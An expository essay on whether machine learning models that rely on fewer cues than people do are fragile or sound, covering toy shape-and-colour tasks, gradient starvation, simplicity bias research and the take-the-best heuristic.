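# Models that rely on fewer cues than people do: alignment or fragility?

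## Cues, sufficient subsets and distribution shift

The examples a machine learning model learns from usually contain more evidence than it needs. A model that learns to recognize ducks in photographs could use the bill, the outline, the feathers or the pond. Each of these usually appears with the label "duck", so a model that used only the pond would still get most photographs right.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a model that relies on fewer cues than people do. It may have found an efficient way to reach the right answer, or it may fail as soon as the setting changes. The difference matters to anyone who has to decide whether a system with good test scores is fit for a hospital or a car. This question has also become confused with whether models should reach their answers the way people do. A toy task introduces most of the terms needed to separate the two questions.

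### One task, four rules

A network has to sort pictures into two classes, A and B. Each picture shows one object on a plain background. Half the training pictures show a red circle and are labelled A, and the other half show a blue square and are labelled B.

Shape and colour are both cues here, meaning properties of the input that carry information about the right answer, and either one alone is enough to determine the answer. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, call this kind of training set diagonal because, in a grid with shapes down one side and colours along the other, the training pictures fill only the diagonal.

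A network could end up with a rule that uses shape, a rule that uses colour, or a rule that uses both. "Both" turns out to cover two quite different rules, one that works like a logical OR and one that works like a logical AND:

- The shape rule gives A for circles and B for squares.
- The colour rule gives A for red and B for blue.
- The either-cue rule accepts whichever cue is present, and tosses a coin if the two disagree.
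- The joint rule gives A only for a red circle and B only for a blue square, and guesses at everything else.

All four score 100% on both the training pictures and fresh pictures from the same source, so an ordinary held-out test cannot distinguish them, and adding more red circles would not help. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls such a setting underspecified. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) calls the group of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set. Which of these models a network learns depends on the training process, which tends to favour simple rules (simplicity bias).

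### Four tests that separate the rules

To tell the rules apart, a tester has to show the network pictures in which shape and colour are not paired as they were in training. Four conditions are enough: both cues as in training, the cues in conflict (blue circles and red squares), shape alone (grey circles and grey squares), and colour alone (red or blue smudges with no outline). With two classes, random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50%.

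| Rule | Both cues | Conflict, scored by shape | Shape alone | Colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Colour | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Either-cue | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Joint | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No two rows match, but dropping a column can make some rules hard to tell apart. The conflict column is the most likely to mislead. If the either-cue rule breaks ties in favour of shape instead of at random, it scores 100% under conflict, just like the shape rule, even though it doesn't need shape. The two rules' scores then differ only on the colour-alone pictures.

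A conflict test forces a choice between cues, so no model can appear fully committed to two cues, even if it has learned both. Scimeca and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose a model is scored twice on every combination in the grid, once with shape as the right answer and once with colour. If it scores 100% on one cue, it must score exactly 1/*L* on the other, where *L* is the number of classes, because the two sets of right answers agree only on the diagonal.

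The cue-conflict test shows which cue the model follows when cues disagree, and the cue-suppression test shows how well the model manages when one cue at a time is weakened. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) use this distinction in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* to challenge a long line of work on image classifiers. They argue that a cue may win a conflict because it is more conspicuous in the altered picture, even though the model depends on something else in ordinary pictures.

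Suppressing a single cue is harder in photographs than in toy images. Greying out a toy object removes its colour completely and leaves its shape alone. Blurring a photograph to weaken its texture also damages outlines, and the strength of a blur has no common unit with the strength of a distortion that scrambles shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that a large drop in accuracy can therefore reflect strong dependence on the cue, heavy damage to the picture, or both. They estimate the damage separately, by measuring how much the operation shrinks differences between categories relative to differences within them, and compare only operations that do about equal damage. Suppression can also produce unfamiliar images. A network trained only on red and blue objects has never seen grey,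 so it may fail on a grey circle because the colour is new.

### Reliance

Reliance is how much a model's accuracy falls when a cue is removed or scrambled and the rest of the input stays the same. Fisher and colleagues define it as the model's expected loss when the cue's values come from other, unrelated examples, divided by its expected loss when they are intact. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means the loss doubles. All four toy rules have zero loss when the cues are intact, so the ratio would require dividing by zero, and a difference in accuracy is more convenient here.

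Removing a cue and scrambling it affect accuracy differently. When colour is removed by turning every object grey, the colour rule and the joint rule each lose 50 points, while the other two lose nothing. When colour is instead scrambled, with each object made red or blue at random, half the objects keep their proper colour by chance. The colour rule again falls to 50%. The either-cue rule gets that half right and guesses on the rest, so it scores 75%, and the joint rule also scores 75%. Scrambling therefore cannot distinguish the either-cue rule from the joint rule, even though, of the two, only the joint rule loses accuracy when a cue is removed.

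Measuring reliance by removing one cue at a time also gives an odd result, because the either-cue rule then shows zero reliance on colour and zero on shape. The rule does depend on these cues, but its output changes only when both are removed. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of cues sufficient if the model's output stays about the same when only those cues remain, and necessary if removing them returns the output to its baseline. Removing one cue at a time therefore tests whether each cue is necessary. Under the either-cue rule each cue is sufficient and neither is necessary, while under the joint rule each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

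### Minimal sufficient subsets

A minimal sufficient subset is a set of cues that is enough for the model's decision but would not be enough if any one cue were removed. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) define this formally in *What made you do this?*. Let *f* be the model's confidence in its answer and τ the threshold at which it commits. A subset *S* of the input *x* is sufficient if *f*(*x*<sub>S</sub>) ≥ τ, where *x*<sub>S</sub> is the input with everything outside *S* masked. It is minimal if no smaller set inside *S* also reaches τ. Sufficiency alone doesn't narrow down the cues, since the whole input is always sufficient.

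For a red circle, the shape rule has one such subset, {shape}, and the colour rule has {colour}. The either-cue rule has two, {shape} and {colour}. The joint rule has one, {shape, colour}.

Narrow reliance means depending on one or a few cues when others would also give the answer, as the shape rule and the colour rule do. Redundant reliance means using several cues so that the decision survives the loss of any one of them, as the either-cue rule does. As a first approximation, redundancy is the number of minimal sufficient subsets a model has. Counting subsets is better than counting cues because a rule can use more cues and be easier to disrupt. The joint rule uses more cues than the shape rule, but it fails if either cue is lost.

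Real networks are less clear-cut, because their confidence comes in degrees. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) calls a model disjunctive if any one of several small subsets of the input is enough for its decision, and compositional if it builds up confidence from many parts, so that losing one only lowers it. Either kind of model can keep its decision when something blocks part of the view.

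Counting minimal sufficient subsets needs care because they can differ in size and overlap. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server that goes down if its power supply fails or if both of its mirrored disks fail. Either failure is a minimal cause of the outage, though one involves a single part and the other two. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) discusses a text model for which "Tastes good" and "Tastes refreshing" are each sufficient, so removing "Tastes" breaks both subsets. The search procedure of Carter and colleagues returns only subsets with no member in common, so it would find just one of these. That is a defect when listing explanations, but arguably the right answer when judging redundancy.

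The number of minimal sufficient subsets also depends on the units they are made of. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) describes an all-green picture and a classifier that requires at least half the pixels to be green. Any half of the pixels is then a minimal sufficient subset, so a ten-pixel picture has 252, but these are not 252 independent reasons. The count is informative only when the units are cues named in advance, such as shape and colour.

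How the missing cues are treated can also change the result. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) describes a definition that varies the other features instead of masking them, and requires the decision to hold with at least some probability δ. If a circle's colour is chosen at random, the either-cue rule gives A three times in four. With δ at 0.95, shape is then no longer sufficient, and the test can't distinguish this rule, the most redundant of the four, from the joint rule. If the colours are instead drawn from the training data, where circles are always red, shape counts as sufficient even for the colour rule, which ignores shape. Masking avoids both results, but it gives the model inputs unlike any it was trained on.

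### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Mucsányi and colleagues distinguish several kinds. The new data may contain values absent from the training data, such as green objects. It may contain familiar values in unfamiliar combinations, such as red squares. An adversary may also pick the worst cases.

Suppose the supplier runs out of blue paint and the squares start arriving red. The shape rule still scores 100%. The colour rule gets the circles right and every square wrong, so it drops to 50%. The either-cue rule and the joint rule guess on the squares and end at 75%. Shape is a stable cue under this shift because it keeps its relation to the right answer, and colour is unstable. Now suppose instead that the colours stay the same but the camera loses focus until outlines disappear. Colour is now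 the stable cue, and the shape rule falls to 50%. The either-cue rule stays at 100%.

Whether a cue is stable therefore depends on the particular shift, which the training set does not contain. The example also shows that a redundant cue fully compensates for one that goes missing, but only partly for one that becomes misleading.

In *Shortcuts*, a 2020 essay in The Gradient, Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions, which reveal that it doesn't match what its makers intended. Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends partly on that intention. The toy network's colour rule is a shortcut if the network is meant to sort parts by shape, but if it is meant to check their paint, the shape rule is the shortcut.

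### Encoded cues and used cues

A network that follows the colour rule may still encode shape internally. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the network's internal activations. If the probe can tell circles from squares, the network encodes shape, but shape may not affect the network's answer.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, propose erasing the property from the activations and checking whether behaviour changes. Because almost any damage might hurt performance, they add a control that removes the same number of directions at random. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly argues that an intervention is needed to establish causal relevance when probes read truthfulness in language models. Conversely, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, argue that a part of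 a network may influence the output even though a probe recovers little from it.

In the toy task's training pictures, the labels "red" and "circle" apply to the same pictures, so a probe for colour is also a probe for shape, and erasing one cue may erase the other. The intervention, like the four tests, therefore needs pictures in which one cue appears without the other. Narrow reliance depends only on the cues a network uses to decide, so a network that encodes ten cues but decides by one is narrow.

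### Fewer cues, or different ones

"The model does not use the cues people use" can mean that it uses fewer cues or that it uses different ones. Suppose people classify toy pictures by shape and colour, and each picture also carries a small watermark that matches its class. A model that uses only shape relies on fewer cues than people do, while a model that uses shape and the watermark relies on the same number of cues but not the same ones. A model that uses only the watermark differs in both ways, because it relies on a single cue that people don't use.

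*Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) provides measures that distinguish these cases. Ground truth coverage is the share of people's cues that the model also uses, and saliency coverage is the share of the model's cues that people also use. The shape-only model scores ½ on the first and 1 on the second, the shape-and-watermark model scores ½ on both, and the watermark-only model scores 0 on both. The familiar claim that image classifiers follow texture where people follow shape means that they use different cues, but not necessarily fewer.

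Boggust and colleagues call the shape-only pattern "sufficient subset" when the model's answer is correct. Their example is a classifier that recognises a tractor mainly by its tyre, while the human annotation covers the whole tractor. They allow that the annotation may include more than anyone needs, or that the tyre may be enough for these photographs but not for others. Much of the dispute over models that rely on few cues is about which of these readings to prefer.

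### Alignment and the three positions

In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that a system pursues what people want. Aligned cue use is narrower and means that a system reaches its decisions through cues that people would accept as reasons for them. People need not rely on those cues themselves. For example, someone who recognises a tractor by looking at the whole vehicle may still accept the tyre as a reason for the label, but would not accept a watermark.

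Three positions follow, and the shape-only model is a good place to see them part.

- Narrow reliance is fragile: a model that rests on shape alone has nothing left when the camera loses focus, so its narrowness is a warning sign however good the cue looks today.
- Narrow reliance is sound: if shape is enough for the right answer, a model that stops there has done its job, and people have no cause to demand further reasons.
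- What counts is which cues a model uses, not how many: the shape-only model will do well wherever shape is stable and badly wherever it is not, and the same goes for a model with ten cues.

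## The case that relying on few cues is fragile

Training changes a network's weights in response to its errors. Once the network can sort the training examples correctly using one cue, little error remains, so it learns little or nothing about other cues that would have given the same answers. If the cue it learned later disappears or changes its meaning, the network has learned no other cue well enough to use instead. As in the toy task, an ordinary held-out test doesn't reveal this weakness.

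Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) generalised this view in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, which traces a number of seemingly unrelated failures to one cause, shortcut learning. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

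Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network could have used shape, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location instead, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Geirhos and colleagues blame discriminative learning, in which a model only has to tell classes apart. The model can rely on "any feature that is sufficient to reliably discriminate on a given dataset", and doesn't need to learn more about what a star or a cow looks like.

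The cow and pneumonia cases involve cues that nobody would accept as reasons, so they show a bad choice of cue at least as clearly as a shortage of cues. An argument against relying on few cues in general needs two further claims. The first is that training tends to leave a network with a single easy cue even when several good ones are available. The second is that easy cues are no more likely than hard ones to be stable. Most work since 2020 concerns the first claim. The second remains closer to a conjecture. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) hypothesize in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that the cues that later fail tend to be the simple ones.

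### How an easy cue starves the others

One mechanism behind the first claim is called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the idea into a general account in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss, log(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>). Here *m* is the example's margin, which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly and larger when it does so more confidently. The size of the loss's slope, 1/(1 + e<sup>m</sup>), scales how much the example changes the weights. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2, and below 0.01 at 5. The same factor applies to every cue in the example, so a cue that raises the margin quickly weakens the signal for learning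 the others.

For example, suppose a linear model's score is the weighted sum of two cues, and both weights start at zero. The cues have the values 3 and 1 in every example of class A, and −3 and −1 in every example of class B. Each cue predicts the class perfectly, but the first has three times the magnitude of the second.

Each weight moves in proportion to the pull (0.5) times the cue's value, so with a step size of 0.2, the first update moves the weights to 0.3 and 0.1. The margin is now 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1, and the pull drops to 0.27. The second update adds only about 0.16 and 0.05 to the weights, and the pull drops to 0.18. The weights stay in the ratio 3 to 1 however long training runs. The cues' contributions to the margin are in the ratio 9 to 1, because each contribution is the weight times the cue's value, and both are three times as large for the strong cue. If the strong cue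 is missing, a tenth of the margin remains.

Starvation shows up only when we compare the two-cue model with one that has just the weak cue, so the ratio alone doesn't reveal it. When the two-cue model reaches a margin of 5, the weak cue contributes 0.5 of that 5. A model with only the weak cue, trained for the same time with small steps, would have reached a margin of about 2.6.

Losing nine tenths of the margin may not change accuracy, because a tenth of a positive margin is still positive. The table compares the trained model with a balanced one whose cues contribute equally. The noise condition replaces the strong cue with random values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

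| Model | Both cues intact | Strong cue blank | Strong cue replaced by noise | Strong cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (9 to 1) | 100% | 100% | 63% | 0% |
| Balanced (1 to 1) | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 50% |

If the strong cue is blank and nothing else disturbs the score, the trained model loses no accuracy. The imbalance matters when noise replaces the strong cue, because the large weight amplifies the noise and the weak cue can't offset it. If the strong cue is reversed, it always overrides the weak one. So the linear case supports a weaker claim than "nothing is left", namely that the model still uses the weak cue but gives it too little weight to withstand much interference.

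Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in a two-class task with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights. The proof assumes the network is so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights (the "neural tangent kernel" regime). Its "features" are mathematical directions along which training can change the output, and they need not correspond to properties like shape or colour.

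An experiment in the same work shows that the effect can be abrupt in a nonlinear network. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two classes of points in a plane, using both axes. After a slight shift of the points made the classes just separable by a straight line, the network used only the horizontal axis, and its boundary lay very close to the data. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

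Pezeshki and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network trained on the book can score perfectly by finding the arrows, so training doesn't push it to learn chess, even though the book contains everything needed to learn it. They object to the network's failure to learn chess and see no harm in its learning the arrows. That distinction probably makes this the clearest statement of the fragility position.

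### One simple cue against 249 complex ones

Shah and colleagues supplied the most striking evidence for simplicity bias. Earlier work had mostly treated this bias as a benefit that helps explain why large networks don't overfit, and had not defined "simple" precisely. Before training any models, Shah and colleagues defined a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the cue allows.

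Their synthetic data has two main kinds of cue. A linear cue takes values between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separates them. A slab cue arranges the classes in alternating bands along a line, so separating five bands takes four thresholds. Each cue alone is enough for 100% accuracy.

To find out which cues a network used, Shah and colleagues scrambled some of them and measured the result by AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1.0 for a perfect ranking of the examples and 0.5 for chance. In the most lopsided test, one linear cue stood beside 249 slab cues:

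- When they scrambled the one simple cue, AUC fell to 0.5.
- When they scrambled all 249 complex cues at once, AUC stayed at 1.0.

A rule that could use either cue would have stayed above chance in the first test, and a rule that needed both would have lost accuracy in the second. Only a rule that uses the simple cue and ignores the rest fits both results. Even the network's raw scores hardly changed when the complex cues were random, so a monitor that checks for falling confidence could miss such a shift.

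The networks ignored the complex slab cues only when a simpler cue was present. When Shah and colleagues deleted the simple cue and trained again on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy from the slab cues, so they had enough capacity and data to learn them.

Each image in the second data set joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class a zero sits above a car, and in the other a one sits above a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet50 and DenseNet121, reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone. Swapping the photographs at random did not change their accuracy, although one of the four, GoogLeNet, can tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. The networks were also easy to attack through the digit. When Shah and colleagues computed one small disturbance that would fool DenseNet121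 across many images, 99.3% of it fell on the digit pixels.

Later work has found a similar but less extreme result. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the joined images and, by treating the top components of a spectral analysis as the most important features, finds networks that do use the photograph. So networks that use the harder half exist, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

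Scimeca and colleagues found a milder bias in less artificial settings. On simple drawn objects with equally predictive cues, a plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer relied almost exclusively on colour, but a ResNet also used scale, shape and orientation to some extent. On photographs of faces, no single cue dominated as much, though the models relied more on ethnicity than on gender or age. When the experimenters left out the leading cue, the models relied most on scale for the objects and gender for the faces.

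### Predictive cues and available cues

When several cues predict the label equally well, which one a network uses must depend on something else. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that earlier work had conflated. A cue's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and its *availability* is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In the linear example, the two cues had equal predictivity but differed in availability, with strengths of 3 and 1.

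Hermann and colleagues generated data from two hidden quantities, a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that was right no more often than that. They made the shortcut more available by scaling it up, then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, because that classifier may also use the shortcut to some extent. When the two cues were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. With enough scaling, they favoured the shortcut even when it was right less often than the core cue, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks.

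The same thing happened in pictures that contained a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the class. A ResNet-18 relied on the larger object, even when the smaller one was more reliable. This suggests that one reason models so often rely on backgrounds over foreground objects is simply that backgrounds cover more pixels.

They then used Waterbirds, a data set of land and water birds pasted onto land and water scenes. They held the bird's predictivity at 99% and made the background increasingly predictive. Accuracy on birds in the wrong scene fell far more steeply than an optimal classifier's would have, but recovered when they shrank the background or removed its colour. These changes altered the background's availability but not its predictivity, so the recovery is good evidence that availability itself affects which cue a network uses. However, availability and predictivity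 aren't completely independent, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label.

Hermann and colleagues also prove that very wide two-layer networks with the common ReLU activation (which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero) favour the more available of two equally predictive cues. The proof assumes that examples vary little within a class and replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

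They prove that linear networks have no such bias. This is compatible with the 9-to-1 split above because the theorem concerns something different, namely whether slightly scaling a cue changes the form of the learned function. A linear network in this setting has only one function to learn, and that function already leans towards the stronger cue, so scaling changes only its size.

Their experiments with linear models also showed little bias, but for another reason. The classes overlapped, so logistic regression had a definite best solution, which compensates for any change in a cue's scale. For example, doubling a cue's values halves its best weight. In the worked example, the classes don't overlap, so the weights can grow forever, and the strengths of the cues determine their direction. At least for linear models, the bias therefore depends a good deal on whether some rule fits every training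 example.

### What the proofs cover

Shah and colleagues prove their result for a simplified version of the slab data, with one linear cue, one three-band cue and many coordinates of noise. They use a network with one hidden layer and train only that layer's weights. After a short run of gradient descent, the weights on the linear cue are larger than those on the three-band cue by a factor of roughly √*d*, where *d* is the number of input coordinates. The three-band weights have hardly moved from their random starting values.

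Starvation doesn't fully explain this, because the proof uses a different loss (hinge loss) and the linear cue is already ahead before margins grow. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) explains why. Every example pushes the linear cue's weight the same way, so the pushes add up. But for the three-band cue, one class lies on both sides of the other, so examples on the left and right push in opposite directions. The paper also notes that optimisers that don't use gradients favour simple solutions too, possibly because simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights. If so, replacing gradient descent wouldn't remove the bias.

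Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the proof to a much broader class of data. One cue must separate the classes linearly with a sufficient margin. There can be any number of other cues, and at least one of them must also separate the classes perfectly, but not linearly. The trained network then depends only on the linear cue. The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, training that converges, and cues that vary independently within each class. The last assumption is strong for photographs, where a bird's outline and plumage vary together.

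They also tested the idea on real images, by training a small network on the 2,048 features that a pretrained ResNet-50 extracts. On a two-class set of photographs, the network relied almost entirely on one direction in this feature space. Accuracy fell only from 93% to 90% when they swapped everything outside that direction between images, but it fell to chance when they swapped the direction itself. On Waterbirds, the network needed only three directions. Yet a new network trained without those directions still did well, so the other directions also contained useful information.

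A classifier that relies on one direction may still use several cues. The ResNet's features come from long training on varied images, and a single direction through them could combine evidence from the beak, the wings and the water. The result shows that the last stage of the classifier is narrow, but not how many cues feed into that stage.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a proof that follows both layers of a network through training. The inputs are made of many bits, each +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two bits differ, a rule known as XOR, and neither bit is informative by itself. A third bit usually matches the label, so it offers a shortcut that uses one bit instead of two.

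At first, the network's weight on the shortcut grows exponentially, while its weight on the XOR rule grows from a much smaller start. Starvation follows because the examples on which the shortcut works acquire large margins and contribute less to the gradient, so the weight on the XOR rule stays close to its initial value. As the number of bits grows, accuracy approaches 100% where the third bit matches the label and 0% where it doesn't, after training on roughly as much data as the network would need to learn XOR if the third bit carried no information. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks that see fresh examples at every step, and it requires the share of exceptions to the shortcut to shrink towards zero as the number of bits grows.

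### When the easy cue is sometimes wrong

That last condition leads to an objection. In most of these experiments and proofs, the easy cue is always or nearly always right, but real cues are seldom that reliable. For example, a network that relies on grass to recognize cows will misclassify training images of cows on beaches. Those errors continue to change the weights, so the network should go on to learn a better cue.

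Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear cue so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while each slab cue could still give 100%. The networks still relied on the linear cue alone, and scored about 95% on test data. Without the linear cue, the same networks reached 100%. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't help. In this setting, relying on one cue lowered accuracy even without a distribution shift, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network stops at one cue because one cue is enough.

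Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found a similar failure in a linear model. The inputs contained a stable cue that was always right, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time but had values ten times as large, and 298 coordinates of noise. The model fitted all 1,000 training examples, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

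This happens because logistic loss on separable data drives a linear model towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A cue with values ten times as large needs a tenth of the weight. Where the shortcut is wrong, the model fits the examples by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that combining the shortcut with memorisation can require smaller weights than using the stable cue, provided that the exceptions are few, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise coordinates. The objection is therefore right that the exceptions keep influencing training, but they may lead the model to memorise noise instead of using a better cue.

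The same pattern appears in photographs of celebrities, with a cue that nobody designed. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell blond from dark hair in the CelebA collection, where blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. Accuracy was 94.6% on average but 40.4% for blond men, the worst group. The network relied on gender even though hair colour was visible in the pictures.

Another of their tests is weaker evidence than it may look. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing, and a model trained in the standard way scored 23.7% on the test. But they had also deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so any sensible learner would have used it.

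The objection is stronger against the claim that the harder cue is never learned. LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations in which exceptions to the shortcut were a fixed and fairly large share of the data. The network still learned the shortcut first, but the shortcut's growth then reversed, and several neurons began to learn the XOR rule. In a simplified model of a single neuron, they derive how fast the XOR rule grows when a share λ of the examples are exceptions: 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). The rate is about 0.40 for one exception in ten examples, 0.09 for one in a hundred and 0.014 for one in a thousand. A model therefore still learns the better rule when exceptions are rare, but slowly enough that training may end first.

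Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, report the same order of events on coloured digits, where the network learned colour quickly and later came to rely mainly on the digit. Noise in the images strengthened the bias, and smaller training batches weakened it. The batch-size result fits their theory, in which computing each update from the whole data set favours the shortcut and small random batches favour the intended cue. The theory assumes squared-error loss and a network that has already split into separate parts for the two cues, so it may not apply to ordinary classifiers. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that more data can also move a network from a simple shortcut to a more complex cue. But more data does not guarantee this shift. *Sometimes less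 is more* (2026) describes work from the same year in which the simplicity bias of Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, is strong enough that researchers can construct noisy data sets from which Transformers fail to learn.

The finding that networks learn easy cues first has therefore held up better than the finding that they learn only those cues. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with frequent exceptions to the shortcut, the network ended up with one group of neurons for the shortcut and another for XOR, and it eventually classified the exceptions correctly too.

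## The case that relying on few cues is sound

In Shah and colleagues' main experiments, each cue that the networks ignored could classify the data perfectly on its own. In real data, cues are usually weak and often overlap, and a model has to estimate from a limited sample how much weight to give each one. Poor estimates make predictions worse, so a model can predict better by ignoring some cues.

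### What an extra cue costs

A model learns from one sample out of the many it could have received. Its expected squared error on new cases has three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose the same method built a model from every possible sample of a given size. *Bias* is the gap between the average of those models and the truth, and *variance* measures how widely the models scatter around their average. *Noise* is the part of the outcome that no model can predict. Adding a cue tends to lower bias, because the model can fit more patterns, and to raise variance, because there is one more weight to estimate.

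In ordinary linear regression, estimating the weights of *k* cues from *n* training examples adds σ²*k*/*n* to the expected squared error at the cue values in the training set, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 20 examples, this is 0.5σ² for ten cues and 0.05σ² for one. Dropping nine of the ten cues therefore reduces the expected error if together they would have removed less than 0.45σ². With 100 examples that threshold falls to 0.09σ², so more of the cues are worth keeping.

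Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate the trade-off with temperatures. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to 30 noisy readings from an invented location where the true pattern was a cubic curve. A quadratic predicted new readings better than a tenth-degree curve, even though only the tenth-degree curve could match the true pattern.

### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a family of rules that decide on a single reason. The best known, *take-the-best*, judges which of two objects has more of something, for example which of two cities has more inhabitants. Its cues are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. The rule has three steps:

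1. Rank the cues by *validity*, the share of correct answers a cue gives among the pairs on which it differs.
2. Go down the list until a cue is present for one object and absent for the other.
3. Choose the object that has the cue, and ignore all the cues below it.

A cue that gives four right answers and one wrong one has a validity of 0.8. The calculation treats each cue separately, so the rule doesn't account for how much two cues overlap.

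Gigerenzer and Brighton review a 1999 study by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein that compared take-the-best with multiple regression and *tallying*, which counts the cues in favour of each object and weights them equally. The study used 20 data sets, with tasks such as judging which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from one part of the data and was tested on the rest.

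| Method | Cues looked up per decision | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 68% |

Regression fitted the training data best but predicted worst. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression. Gigerenzer and Brighton call such findings *less-is-more effects*, meaning that beyond some point, more information or computation lowers accuracy even if it takes no extra time or effort.

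Stronger competing methods did no better than take-the-best on the city task. In 2003, Chater and colleagues reported that a neural network and other complex methods matched or overtook take-the-best once they had enough training data. Brighton reanalysed the comparison and found that the test had included the training cases, which favours methods that overfit. With separate test cases, take-the-best outperformed them at every sample size.

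Take-the-best ranks cues by their validity. A more elaborate version ranks each cue by how well it does on the pairs that earlier cues leave undecided. This version uses more information and fits the training data better, but it predicted less accurately than plain take-the-best, only matching the complex methods. Gigerenzer and Brighton used simulated data, for which they knew the truth, to trace such differences almost entirely to variance. In a simulated environment with uncorrelated cues, however, the more elaborate version was more accurate, even though plain take-the-best had no bias there.

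Şimşek and Buckmann (2015) found more modest results in a larger comparison, *Learning From Small Samples*. They used 63 data sets of 13 to 601 objects and trained each method on half the objects. Mean accuracy was 74.7% for logistic regression, 74.6% for decision trees, 74.3% for take-the-best, 73.4% for a rule that used the same cue for every decision, and 72.5% for tallying. The single-cue rule was only 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the best method.

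Such a rule can also be learned from few examples, because it has little to estimate. Suppose a cue points the right way 80% of the time, but the learner has to discover its direction. Şimşek and Buckmann's formulas give an expected accuracy of 68% after one informative example and 74% after three, compared with 80% if the direction were known.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to neural networks. In Şimşek and Buckmann's tests, the most accurate method when training examples were very few was usually tallying, which uses every cue. Tallying avoids estimating weights, while take-the-best uses fewer cues. The statistical argument therefore supports estimating fewer quantities, and using fewer cues is only one way to do that.

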